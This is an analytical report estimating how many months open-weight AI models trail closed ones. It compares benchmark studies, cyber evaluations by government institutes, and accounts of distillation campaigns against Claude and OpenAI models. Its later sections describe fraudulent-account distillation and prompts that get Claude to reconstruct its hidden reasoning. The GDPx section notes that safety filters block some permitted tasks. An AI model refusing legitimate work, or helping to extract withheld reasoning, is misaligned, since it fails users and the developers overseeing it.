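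The average also hides large differences between tests. In April, when the overall gap was 6 points, three leading open models were competitive on the easier parts of the index but well behind on the hardest. They scored 34% to 36% on Humanity's Last Exam, against 44% for GPT-5.5 and 45% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On CritPt, a test of research-level physics, they scored 4% to 12%, against GPT-5.5's 27%. On a hard set of command-line tasks, they scored 43% to 46%, against GPT-5.5's 61%.

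### Mozilla's estimate from task length

*The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Firefox maker Mozilla, uses data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. This is easier to interpret than index points. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, has a time horizon of about 12 hours.

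Mozilla fitted growth curves to the time horizons of open and closed models and found that open models lagged by about 4.4 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts. Closed models' time horizons doubled every 5.5 months, so the lag means they were 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as those of open models. When the best closed model has a time horizon of 12 hours, the best open model has one of about seven hours.

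The ECI gives a similar result. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. Mozilla reports an ECI gap of 5 points on 1 September, which would make the time horizons of closed models about twice as long as those of open models. At the frontier's usual rate of 14 points a year, 5 points is about 4.3 months of progress.

Mozilla's growth rates are harder to reconcile with the other evidence. Mozilla estimates that time horizons double every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates were constant, the lag would shrink by about 0.4 months every month. It would have been more than nine months a year earlier and would disappear in about 11 months. Epoch AI's average lag, first three months and then four, shows no such decline.

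There are two likely reasons. Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction, and small errors in either growth rate would change the trend considerably. METR's tasks are also largely software work, where open developers have caught up fastest, according to Doubleword's figures. The 4.4-month estimate agrees well with other measurements of the present lag, but the difference in growth rates is a poor basis for predicting when the lag will end.

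### Estimates for single skills

Epoch AI's overall estimate dates from May, but its later work covers some narrower skills. *Open-weight models*, its list of research on the subject, includes a cybersecurity study from 16 October. In that study, GLM-5.3 was the best open model on a version of the ECI for cyber skills, matching the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In July, Britain's AISI, a government institute that tests AI models, had estimated the cyber lag at four to seven months.

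Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months on a visual and spatial reasoning test it published on 23 September. The test uses 60 photos from the assembly of three pieces of IKEA furniture, and the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. Because the test is small and unusual, the exact lag matters less than the fact that open models were further behind on it than on the general indices. Those indices contain many tests of the coding and agentic skills that open developers concentrate on.

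### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | What it measures | Tests used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, August 2026 | Time from Claude Opus 4.5's release to the first open match | Four agentic benchmarks | 4.8 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Average lag, January 2023 to October 2025 | ECI | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average lag, January to May 2026, 5% rule | ECI | 4 months |
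| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The same, but the open model must score higher | ECI | 6 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Lag of GLM-5.2 at release | Intelligence Index | 3.4 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Lag of Kimi K3 at announcement | Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Lag of Kimi K3 at announcement | ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Lag between fitted growth curves | METR's time horizons | 4.4 months |
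| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Lag in spatial reasoning | Furniture assembly photos | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Lag of GLM-5.3 in cybersecurity | ECI for cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | Progress Index | 2.1 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December | Progress Index | 3.1 months |

SemiAnalysis's figure of 4.8 months is close to Mozilla's 4.4 and Epoch AI's four partly by coincidence. SemiAnalysis measured how long open models took to reach a fixed target, while Mozilla and Epoch AI measured how far open models lagged behind a moving frontier.

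The two approaches can produce very different estimates even on the same index. In July 2026, scaling01 put Kimi K3's lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI, but expected Chinese models to take 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, counting from its April announcement. That forecast may have been too pessimistic. scaling01 estimated that Mythos Preview was only a point above Fable 5 on the ECI, and by November Kimi K3.1 Pro was level with the newer Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index. If the ECI shows the same, open developers took about seven months to match Mythos Preview, which is still longer than any of the ordinary lag estimates for Kimi K3.

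Average lags are also longer than lags at release, because an open model's lag keeps growing until a better open model replaces it, as Kimi K3.1 Pro's did in November. Epoch AI's daily average includes the time between releases, so it better describes the lag that users of open models experience over a year.

Analysts also use different rules for deciding when a model has caught up. Closed developers release a model every few weeks or months, and an open model usually scores between two of them. Raschka and yaroslavvb measure the lag from the closed model just above it, which gives the shorter lag. scaling01 reports the lags from the models just above and just below, which is why those rows contain ranges. Mozilla instead fits smooth trend lines through all the leading models. When scaling01 tried this, the lag rose to 2.9 months on the Intelligence Index and 6.1 on the ECI, because Kimi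 K3 was ahead of the usual trend for Chinese models.

#### Two indices, opposite trends

The choice of tests has the largest effect on the measured lag. Kimi K3 was little more than a month behind on the Intelligence Index and over four months behind on the ECI, though both estimates used the same announcement date and the same rule. scaling01 calculates that agentic tasks and short coding problems, which Kimi K3 is very good at, made up 58% of the Intelligence Index at the time. The ECI includes more mathematics. Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

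Mozilla also found that the gap varies by task. Kimi K3 led in six of the seven areas of a front-end coding test, but Fable 5 was 92 Elo points ahead on GDPval-AA, which covers professional knowledge work. Under the usual Elo formula, Fable 5 would win about 63% of direct comparisons.

DeepSeek V3, from December 2024, shows the opposite pattern. In the table, each model's lag runs from the first closed model that scored at least as high.

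| Open model | Lag on the Intelligence Index | Lag on the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | 9.8 months | About 3.5 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2 months | 4.4 months |

V3's ECI lag follows from Epoch AI's scores, on which V3 beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not o1-preview, released three and a half months before V3. Between the two models, the lag fell by almost 90% on the Intelligence Index but rose slightly on the ECI.

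The Intelligence Index probably exaggerates the fall in the lag. yaroslavvb applied its June 2026 version to every model, including those from 2023 and 2024, and warns that older models score so low on today's hard tests that their order is unreliable. Many of those tests also involve agentic work, which open developers were not yet concentrating on when DeepSeek built V3. The ECI includes older, easier benchmarks that can still distinguish between the older models, so it is the better guide to whether the lag has been shrinking since 2023. The Intelligence Index is more useful for choosing a model for today's coding and office work. scaling01 considers it a poor measure of general capability but agrees that its rankings match users' experience well.

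## Whether the lag is longer on tests developers have not seen

Most of the benchmarks behind these estimates are public, so a developer can study the tasks before training a model. Cloutier and colleagues distrust public benchmarks for this reason. Epoch AI says open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because open developers train harder for the public ones. If so, Epoch's four-month estimate of the lag is too short, and SemiAnalysis's catch-up time of 4.8 months may be too short as well.

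### How developers train towards a benchmark

SemiAnalysis chose recent agentic benchmarks to limit memorisation, but using recent benchmarks gives less protection against training on similar tasks. A developer can write new tasks in the same style, each with its own isolated computer environment and automatic checks, and train a model on them with reinforcement learning. The model attempts each task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that passed.

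Practicing on many invented software projects isn't necessarily cheating, since it probably makes a model better at repairing software. But it may also teach the model things that help only on the test, such as how the instructions tend to be worded or what the checks usually cover. The model's score doesn't show how much of its improvement comes from these.

Practicing for a test distorts the measured lag only if one side does more of it. If practice raised only open models' scores by five points on Epoch AI's index, the lag would look about four months shorter.

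According to Interconnects, an AI newsletter, the leading Chinese developers of open models probably focus slightly more on benchmarks than the closed American developers do, because they want to seem always close behind the best closed models. The newsletter also calls it naive to explain their success by overfitting alone, since the models are genuinely strong.

### Public and held-out benchmarks compared

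The tasks in a held-out benchmark are not public, so developers can't train towards them directly. The broadest comparison of public and held-out benchmarks is *How far behind are open models?*, by the team behind WeirdML, a held-out benchmark of unusual machine-learning programming tasks. The paper covers nine public benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and Terminal-Bench, and eight held-out ones, including FrontierMath and METR's time horizons. Open models were four to six months behind closed ones on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the held-out ones.

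For most benchmarks, the team set a threshold at every five percentage points. The lag at each threshold is the time from when the first closed model passes it to when the first open model does. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview was the first model to pass several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 passed some of them 4.3 months later. The whole study has about 110 of these lags.

These intervals are catch-up times, not lags, so they can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's four-month lag. The interval for Kimi K2.5 on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning with visual puzzles, is about ten months, but the team agrees that K2.5 was less than ten months behind the frontier. The team used the same rule for public and held-out benchmarks, though, so those intervals can be compared fairly, and they are almost twice as long on the held-out ones.

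In both sets of benchmarks, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. The two sets have no benchmark in common, so the trend is less likely to be an accident of one or two tests. This trend is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's claim that the catch-up time nearly halved between the reasoning and agentic eras.

An earlier article about WeirdML, *is the gap between open and closed models growing*, disagrees with SemiAnalysis about the reasoning era. The updated R1 reached o1 on SemiAnalysis's tests, but on WeirdML it improved on the original R1 without reaching o1. The Qwen, Kimi and GLM models that followed also fell short on WeirdML, and eleven months after o1's advance, no open model had matched it there.

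#### Why the held-out gap may be too large

Hosting is one of several things that could lengthen the gap on held-out benchmarks even if open developers never trained for a test. To keep their tasks secret, some testers avoid the Chinese developers' own services and use other hosting companies, which promise not to keep data. These companies don't always run the model properly. The Decoder reported that GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond with two hosts and below 40% with two others. The causes included cut-off answers, lower word limits than advertised and settings that never reached the model. Hosts also tended to serve new models worse than established ones, and new models determine the lag.

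Closed developers may also have more access to held-out benchmarks than open developers do. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-2, keeps the test set offline, but anyone testing a closed model has to send the puzzles to that model's developer. The WeirdML team notes that any resulting leak would raise closed models' scores and exaggerate the gap.

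Most benchmarks test more closed models than open ones, which also gives closed models an advantage. When many closed models are near a threshold, one is likely to pass it early through a lucky run, while the few open models have fewer chances. Some important open models were never tested, so the team had to judge for each threshold whether a missing model would have changed the result. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgements, and the team overruled some of them.

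Self-reported scores may make the lag on public benchmarks look too short. Every open model that set a mark on Humanity's Last Exam did so with a score the team had added from public or self-reported sources, because the main data had almost no Chinese open models. The true lag on held-out benchmarks is therefore probably less than twice the lag on public ones.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

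The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, avoided several of these problems by running an open model itself. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond to make sure the model was running properly.

DeepSeek's figures showed V4 Pro to be about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The lag on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index was 2.2 months, close to the lag implied by DeepSeek's figures.

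Two of the nine benchmarks CAISI used, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, were held out. PortBench is CAISI's own test, in which a model has to rewrite a command-line tool in a different programming language.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79 | 63 | 46 | – |
| PortBench (held out) | 78 | 60 | 44 | 41 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
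| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 81 | 79 | 74 | 73 |
| FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 96 | 91 | 90 | 87 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (maths) | 100 | 92 | 97 | 90 |
| PUMaC 2024 (maths) | 96 | 95 | 96 | 93 |
| SMT 2025 (maths) | 99 | 94 | 96 | 92 |

V4 Pro matches Opus 4.6 on most of these tests. It is slightly better at mathematics, level on science and five points behind on SWE-bench Verified. Its deficit comes almost entirely from the top three rows, where it trails by 14 to 17 points. Two of those benchmarks are held out. CAISI built the third from challenges on a cybersecurity training platform, and DeepSeek's report did not include it.

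#### From nine scores to one

CAISI combined the results with item response theory, a method from educational testing. Examiners use it to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty from a table of right and wrong answers. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. Its version gives each model one number and each task one number:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

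CAISI uses the same S-shaped curve as Epoch AI's index, but fits it to single tasks instead of whole benchmarks and gives every task the same slope. Using the same slope assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well.

The formula is easier to use with odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A 50% chance means odds of 1, and an 80% chance means odds of 4. Under the formula, a model's odds on a task are e^(ability − difficulty). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities.

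CAISI reports ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. Opus 4.6 scored 999, so its odds are about three times V4 Pro's.

| V4 Pro's chance on a task | Opus 4.6's chance | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 61% |
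| 50% | 76% | 93% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

Benchmark scores show a smaller gap than that, partly because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. On ARC-AGI-2, 79% against 46% is only about 4.4 times the odds. Suppose V4 Pro has a 90% chance of success on half the tasks and a 10% chance on the rest, for a score of 50%. With 14 times the odds on every task, GPT-5.5 would succeed on 99% of the easy half and 61% of the hard half, for a score of 80%. That is only four times the odds of V4 Pro's 50%.

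#### Objections to the eight months

CAISI says it committed to its benchmark suite in advance and did not choose tests based on results. That rules out the worst kind of selection, in which an American agency picks tests because a Chinese model does badly on them. One of CAISI's charts overstates the contrast by setting DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks beside only those on which V4 Pro lags, but the eight-month estimate doesn't depend on that chart.

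Committing in advance doesn't settle how much each skill should count. CAISI weights five domains equally, and weights each benchmark equally within its domain. ARC-AGI-2 gets a fifth of the total weight because it is the only one of the nine tests that covers abstract reasoning. The cybersecurity test also gets a fifth, and PortBench gets a tenth. V4 Pro does badly on these three tests, which make up half the total, while the three maths contests together make up a fifth. Someone who cared mainly about mathematics and science would find a much shorter lag.

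This choice matters far more than statistical error. CAISI's margin of error for V4 Pro is 28 points either way. The American frontier rose roughly 460 points in the eight and a half months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, so 28 points is about two weeks of progress at that pace.

The individual results have weaknesses too. Outsiders couldn't check PortBench because CAISI had not yet published a full description of it. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's cybersecurity score from a sample of the tasks. A reader of the WeirdML team's article pointed out that CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 were about six points below the official ones. CAISI scores that test differently from ARC Prize, but it scored all the models the same way, so the comparison between them is still valid.

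The same reader asked what V4 Pro's ARC-AGI-2 result would mean under the WeirdML team's method. The team agreed that an official score in that range would add intervals of about five months, measured from closed models released in November 2025, and some of eight or nine months, measured from older ones. It said such scores could change its results. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by more points on ARC-AGI-2 than on any other held-out test, but even that result is compatible with a lag of about five months.

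V4 Pro may not have been the best open model. Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 four days earlier, and CAISI says only that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. Eight months is a sound estimate of V4 Pro's lag on CAISI's mix of skills, but an upper estimate for open models as a group.

### What the cybersecurity tests found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lag in cyber skills in more detail. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first published estimate, put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026. AISI had internally measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

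AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular security skill. The easiest were for people with some technical background, and the hardest were for experts with at least ten years' experience. The second kind was the cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model has to carry out a long sequence of steps without help. AISI estimates that one range, a 32-step exercise, would take a human expert about 20 hours.

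| Open model | Short tasks | 32-step range |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, 4 months older | Level with Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Level with Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

Both open models were further behind on the long exercise. V4 Pro was clearly more than seven months behind, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best closed model at cybersecurity even when it came out. AISI's range of four to seven months therefore describes GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two.

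AISI regards the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. A model that gets stuck halfway may lack the security skill for the next step or may be unable to sustain a long plan, and the results don't show which. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

Kimi K3's results looked much worse. AISI and CAISI tested it together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. That month, K3 was only three points behind the best closed model on Artificial Analysis's general index.

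Those percentages measure a gap in scores, which can't be converted to months without results for older closed models. The American models were unnamed. If they included restricted ones such as Anthropic's Mythos models, part of the gap was due to models that ordinary customers could not use.

Z.ai's own figures for GLM-5.3, released three weeks later, were more favourable. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reported that the model beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a benchmark of finding security flaws, but did less well than Western models on other security and coding tests. The win over Fable 5 means little, because Fable 5 passes cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index.

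#### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5

AISI warned in July that its results did not show whether open models could repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. By the end of the year, one open model had done so. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) reports that Moonshot's model matched Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger defences than the old ones, though neither model completed the hardest range.

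AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that, on one of the ranges, Kimi K3.1 Pro finished the whole exercise in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Ten attempts are too few to show that either model is better, but these results make it unlikely that Mythos 5 is far ahead on that exercise.

Mythos 5 dates from June 2026, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, just under five months later. AISI concludes that the gap "has broadly held" since July. The gap would be about seven months if counted from April, when Anthropic announced the similar Mythos Preview.

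Moonshot reached this level even though it said it had tried to limit the model's hacking ability. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed hacking data before releasing the weights. Some of an open model's lag in cybersecurity may therefore be deliberate, so the lag may not reflect what the developer can do.

### SemiAnalysis's own harder test

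SemiAnalysis launched a benchmark called GDPx on 1 November 2026, ten weeks after its article on open models. SemiAnalysis worked with 14 specialist data companies to make the benchmark's 206 tasks, which cover 11 fields where it expects advanced AI to be most valuable, including chip design, law, biology, quantitative trading and AI research.

The tasks are so hard that the best score on launch day was 12%, by Claude Opus 5.5. By 26 November, newer models had scored higher, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was second with 16.4%. The best model from any other company was Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which was fifth with 10.9%. Another Gemini model was sixth with 10.1%.

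Chinese models, open or closed, can therefore have placed no higher than seventh, with at most 10.1%. That is about half of GPT-6.2 Astra's score and below the best score on launch day. Kan and colleagues single out only one Chinese model for its value, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which just makes the list of models with the best performance for their price, at the cheapest end. GDPx is too new to have scores for a series of older closed models, which are needed to calculate a lag in months.

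The ranking may even overstate how well open models perform relative to closed ones. OpenAI and Anthropic use safety filters that sometimes block tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended. Each blocked task lowers the model's score. Kan and colleagues published a second ranking that leaves out those three fields and gives partial credit for incomplete answers. They think either ranking could be considered correct, since a model that refuses a task is less useful for it but not less intelligent.

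GDPx contrasts with the composite on which SemiAnalysis thought Kimi K3 might beat Fable 5, but comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of training towards benchmarks. Kan and colleagues don't say whether the GDPx tasks are secret, though Moonshot can't have trained Kimi K3.1 Pro on the published benchmark because it announced the model before GDPx appeared. The tasks are also much harder than those in the composite and cover different work.

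### Unseen tests or harder skills

Besides being secret, the held-out benchmarks tend to be harder than the public ones, and many test unusual skills. The WeirdML team split its results by skill and found the longest gap in reasoning, but all three of its reasoning benchmarks were held out. It concluded it had too little data to say much about individual skills.

CAISI's results allow a closer comparison because they include both a public and a held-out test of software engineering. V4 Pro scored five points below Opus 4.6 on the public test, SWE-bench Verified, and 16 points below it on the held-out test, PortBench. Part of the difference between these gaps is due to saturation, which compresses scores on the public test. Converting the scores to odds roughly corrects for this. Opus 4.6's odds of solving a task are then 1.3 times V4 Pro's on the public test and 1.9 times on the held-out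 one. One would expect this pattern if DeepSeek had trained harder for the public test.

But GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, shows the same pattern. It was six points behind Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified and 19 behind on PortBench. V4 Pro led GPT-5.4 mini by three points on PortBench and by an average of three points across the six public tests of software, science and mathematics. If practice had inflated V4 Pro's public scores more than those of closed models, its lead would have shrunk on the held-out test. OpenAI may have trained its small model just as hard for public benchmarks, but in that case the practice isn't limited to open developers. The simpler explanation is that PortBench is difficult and only the largest, most expensive models do well on it.

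That comparison uses one closed model and one held-out test, because CAISI has no ARC-AGI-2 score for GPT-5.4 mini. The GDPx results suggest the same thing, though. Google's closed models were highly praised in November, yet Kan and colleagues found them "decisively behind" OpenAI's and Anthropic's in nearly every field. Closed models can also do well on familiar tests and badly on hard professional work.

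The lag varied with the skill tested even when the same institute, AISI, set all the tests. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short security tasks and almost seven on its long exercise. Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months in spatial reasoning, which it tested with photos of furniture assembly.

Training towards public benchmarks probably makes open models look somewhat closer than they are, but there is little evidence that it accounts for most of the difference. Long tasks, unfamiliar problems and skills that open developers have neglected seem to matter at least as much. The cause may not matter to a buyer, because real work contains plenty of all three. In what it calls speculation, the WeirdML team suggests that the gap is even larger in real work, because closed developers have more business customers and learn from how those customers use the models.

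SemiAnalysis and AISI both measured open models against the closed model Claude Opus 4.5. On SemiAnalysis's public benchmarks, Kimi K2.6 passed it after 4.8 months. On AISI's long exercise, GLM-5.2 was the first open model with a published result at that level, after almost seven months. AISI has published no result for Kimi K2.6, which might have reached that level sooner.

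## How open developers reproduce closed models' advances

Two Chinese companies matched Claude Opus 4.5 within about seven months, even though Anthropic has never published how it trained the model. Cloutier and colleagues see this as part of a cycle in which a closed developer pulls ahead through a research advance, and others then work out what it did and reproduce it.

How open developers reproduce an advance affects how long they will take to catch up next time. OpenAI can shut down suspicious accounts, but it can't stop rivals from using methods they have read about in a paper.

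### From o1 to R1

OpenAI disclosed little about o1. It said that it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length before answering, and that the model's scores rose with more training and with more time to reason. Customers paid for the reasoning but saw only a summary of it.

DeepSeek explained far more in its own paper on R1. It started from the base version of DeepSeek V3, which could only continue a text, and gave it maths and programming problems with answers that a program could check. It used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct answers and properly formatted reasoning, without showing it worked solutions. As training went on, the model wrote longer reasoning and began to recheck its steps, and its score on the 2024 AIME maths exams rose from about 16% to over 70%. DeepSeek called this version R1-Zero. Its reasoning was hard to read and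 sometimes mixed languages, so for R1 DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable solutions and then used reinforcement learning again.

DeepSeek had therefore reproduced what o1 did, though only OpenAI knows whether the method was the same. By then, the idea was already known outside OpenAI. Cloutier and colleagues mention two early clues: an OpenAI paper on rewarding a model for each correct step of its reasoning, and OpenAI's hiring of Noam Brown, who had built poker programs that plan ahead. They add that by mid-2024 every major developer was publishing research on giving models more computing time per answer. The first clue was misleading, since DeepSeek tried rewarding individual steps and abandoned it.

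The speed of the response also suggests that rivals were already close. DeepSeek put a preview of its reasoning model online in November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview, and Moonshot announced its own reasoning model on the same day as R1. Perhaps the most valuable thing OpenAI revealed was that the approach worked.

In written testimony to Congress in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood, who has written for the America First Policy Institute, said that DeepSeek created R1 through a distillation attack, which means training on a rival's outputs without permission. He cited DeepSeek's own description of using external data, but external data need not come from OpenAI. When *Nature* published a version of the R1 paper in 2025, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, though they accepted that the base model had picked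 up AI-written text from the web.

The most detailed accusation is in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI. It lists 12 models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train R1 and V3, but the list doesn't explain how DeepSeek caught up with o1. The list omits o1, and at least eight of the 12 models came out after R1, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. GPT-4o is on the list and could have helped with V3, but it was not a reasoning model. The agencies may be counting later versions of V3, which DeepSeek was still updating in December 2025.

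### Papers, products and people

DeepSeek's paper showed every other developer how to build reasoning models. Open developers gain a lot from publishing, because only one of them has to solve a problem before the rest can use the solution. Closed developers can read the same papers, so publishing helps open developers catch up with one another more than it helps them overtake anyone.

Developers can also learn from using a product, even without a published paper. A customer can see how long a model takes, how much text the developer bills for and which tasks the model handles unusually well. Agents reveal more than chatbots. Claude Code runs on the customer's computer, where a competitor can watch which tools it calls, what it puts in the model's memory and how it recovers from an error. These observations help developers build a harness, but they reveal little about how Anthropic trained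 the model inside it.

Developers may also learn about closed models' advances from people who change jobs. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists returning researchers and outright espionage among the things Chinese developers get from the United States. It is hard to say how much either contributes. Nathan Lambert, who visited several Chinese developers in April 2026, found researchers in their early twenties doing important work on the main models, according to Huxiu's *美国AI研究员Nathan Lambert中国行* (2026). This suggests that the industry doesn't depend on OpenAI veterans.

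### Practice tasks

A developer who knows that reinforcement learning works must still find thousands of suitable tasks. This is fairly easy for maths, because many problems have known answers. But each task for an agent needs a working computer environment and a way to check the result that the model can't cheat. tilmanr and Schaeffer say that Chinese developers buy some of these environments from American suppliers. Lambert told Huxiu that the United States has a more mature industry selling expert training data, which helps its developers in specialised professional fields.

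Tasks also have to be of the right difficulty. The model learns from its successes, so it learns nothing from tasks it never completes. If it attempts each task 64 times with a 1% chance of success per attempt, it will succeed at least once on 47% of the tasks (1 − 0.99⁶⁴). If the chance is 0.01%, it will do so on only 0.6% of them, and the developer will have wasted nearly all of its computing time. A few thousand good solutions to imitate can raise a model's success rate from 0.01% to 1%. A developer without such solutions can get them most quickly from a better model.

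### How distillation works

Distillation is an ordinary training method. A developer sends prompts to a strong model, the "teacher", and trains another model, the "student", to produce similar answers. OpenAI and Anthropic do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) calls distillation illicit when somebody runs a covert, large-scale campaign to copy a model's abilities without authorisation.

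The student learns less from an outsider's campaign than from its own developer's, because the outsider normally gets only text. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each point it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Call the teacher's probability for a token p and the student's q. A developer with full access to the teacher can train the student to minimise

loss = −Σ p × log q

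where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Someone who has only the text knows which token the teacher picked, but not what else it considered. The loss is then simply −log q for that one token.

Suppose the teacher has written "The bug is in the" and gives a probability of 60% to "parser", 30% to "cache" and 10% to "test". A student trained on the full probabilities learns in one step that "cache" was a serious alternative, while a student trained on text sees only the chosen word, usually "parser". With enough samples from exactly this point, the two methods would teach the same thing on average. But estimating the 10% to within about two percentage points would take about 225 samples (0.1 × 0.9 / 0.02²), and long answers rarely reach the same point twice.

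Distillers lose more when the teacher's text leaves out its reasoning, so they try to recover that too. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This may differ from Claude's original reasoning, but a plausible route to a correct answer is still useful for training.

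A model can still learn a great deal from sampled text. DeepSeek trained small versions of Qwen and Llama on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning generated by its own R1 model. The small models became good at maths without any reinforcement learning. One with 32 billion parameters did much better than a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning alone.

Anthropic describes two other ways to use a teacher model. A developer can ask Claude to invent tasks for reinforcement learning, or to grade the student's attempts against a list of criteria. In both cases the student learns from its own attempts rather than by imitating Claude's answers, and Claude does work that would otherwise need expensive experts.

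### What American companies and officials allege

Anthropic gave the most specific figures in February, when it said that three Chinese developers had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions |
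| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic says it identified the developers from IP addresses, request metadata and signs in the infrastructure they used, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same developers. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax while its campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

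By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese developers of training their models on Claude's outputs. WDEZ reported that Anthropic linked the largest campaign to Alibaba. Anthropic said that some developers had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from resellers, and that others had secretly passed their own users' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training.

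OpenAI made similar accusations. In a memo to a House committee on 12 February, it described DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work (Taipei Times, 2026). In September it accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) noted that OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot for part of the campaign but offered no hard evidence.

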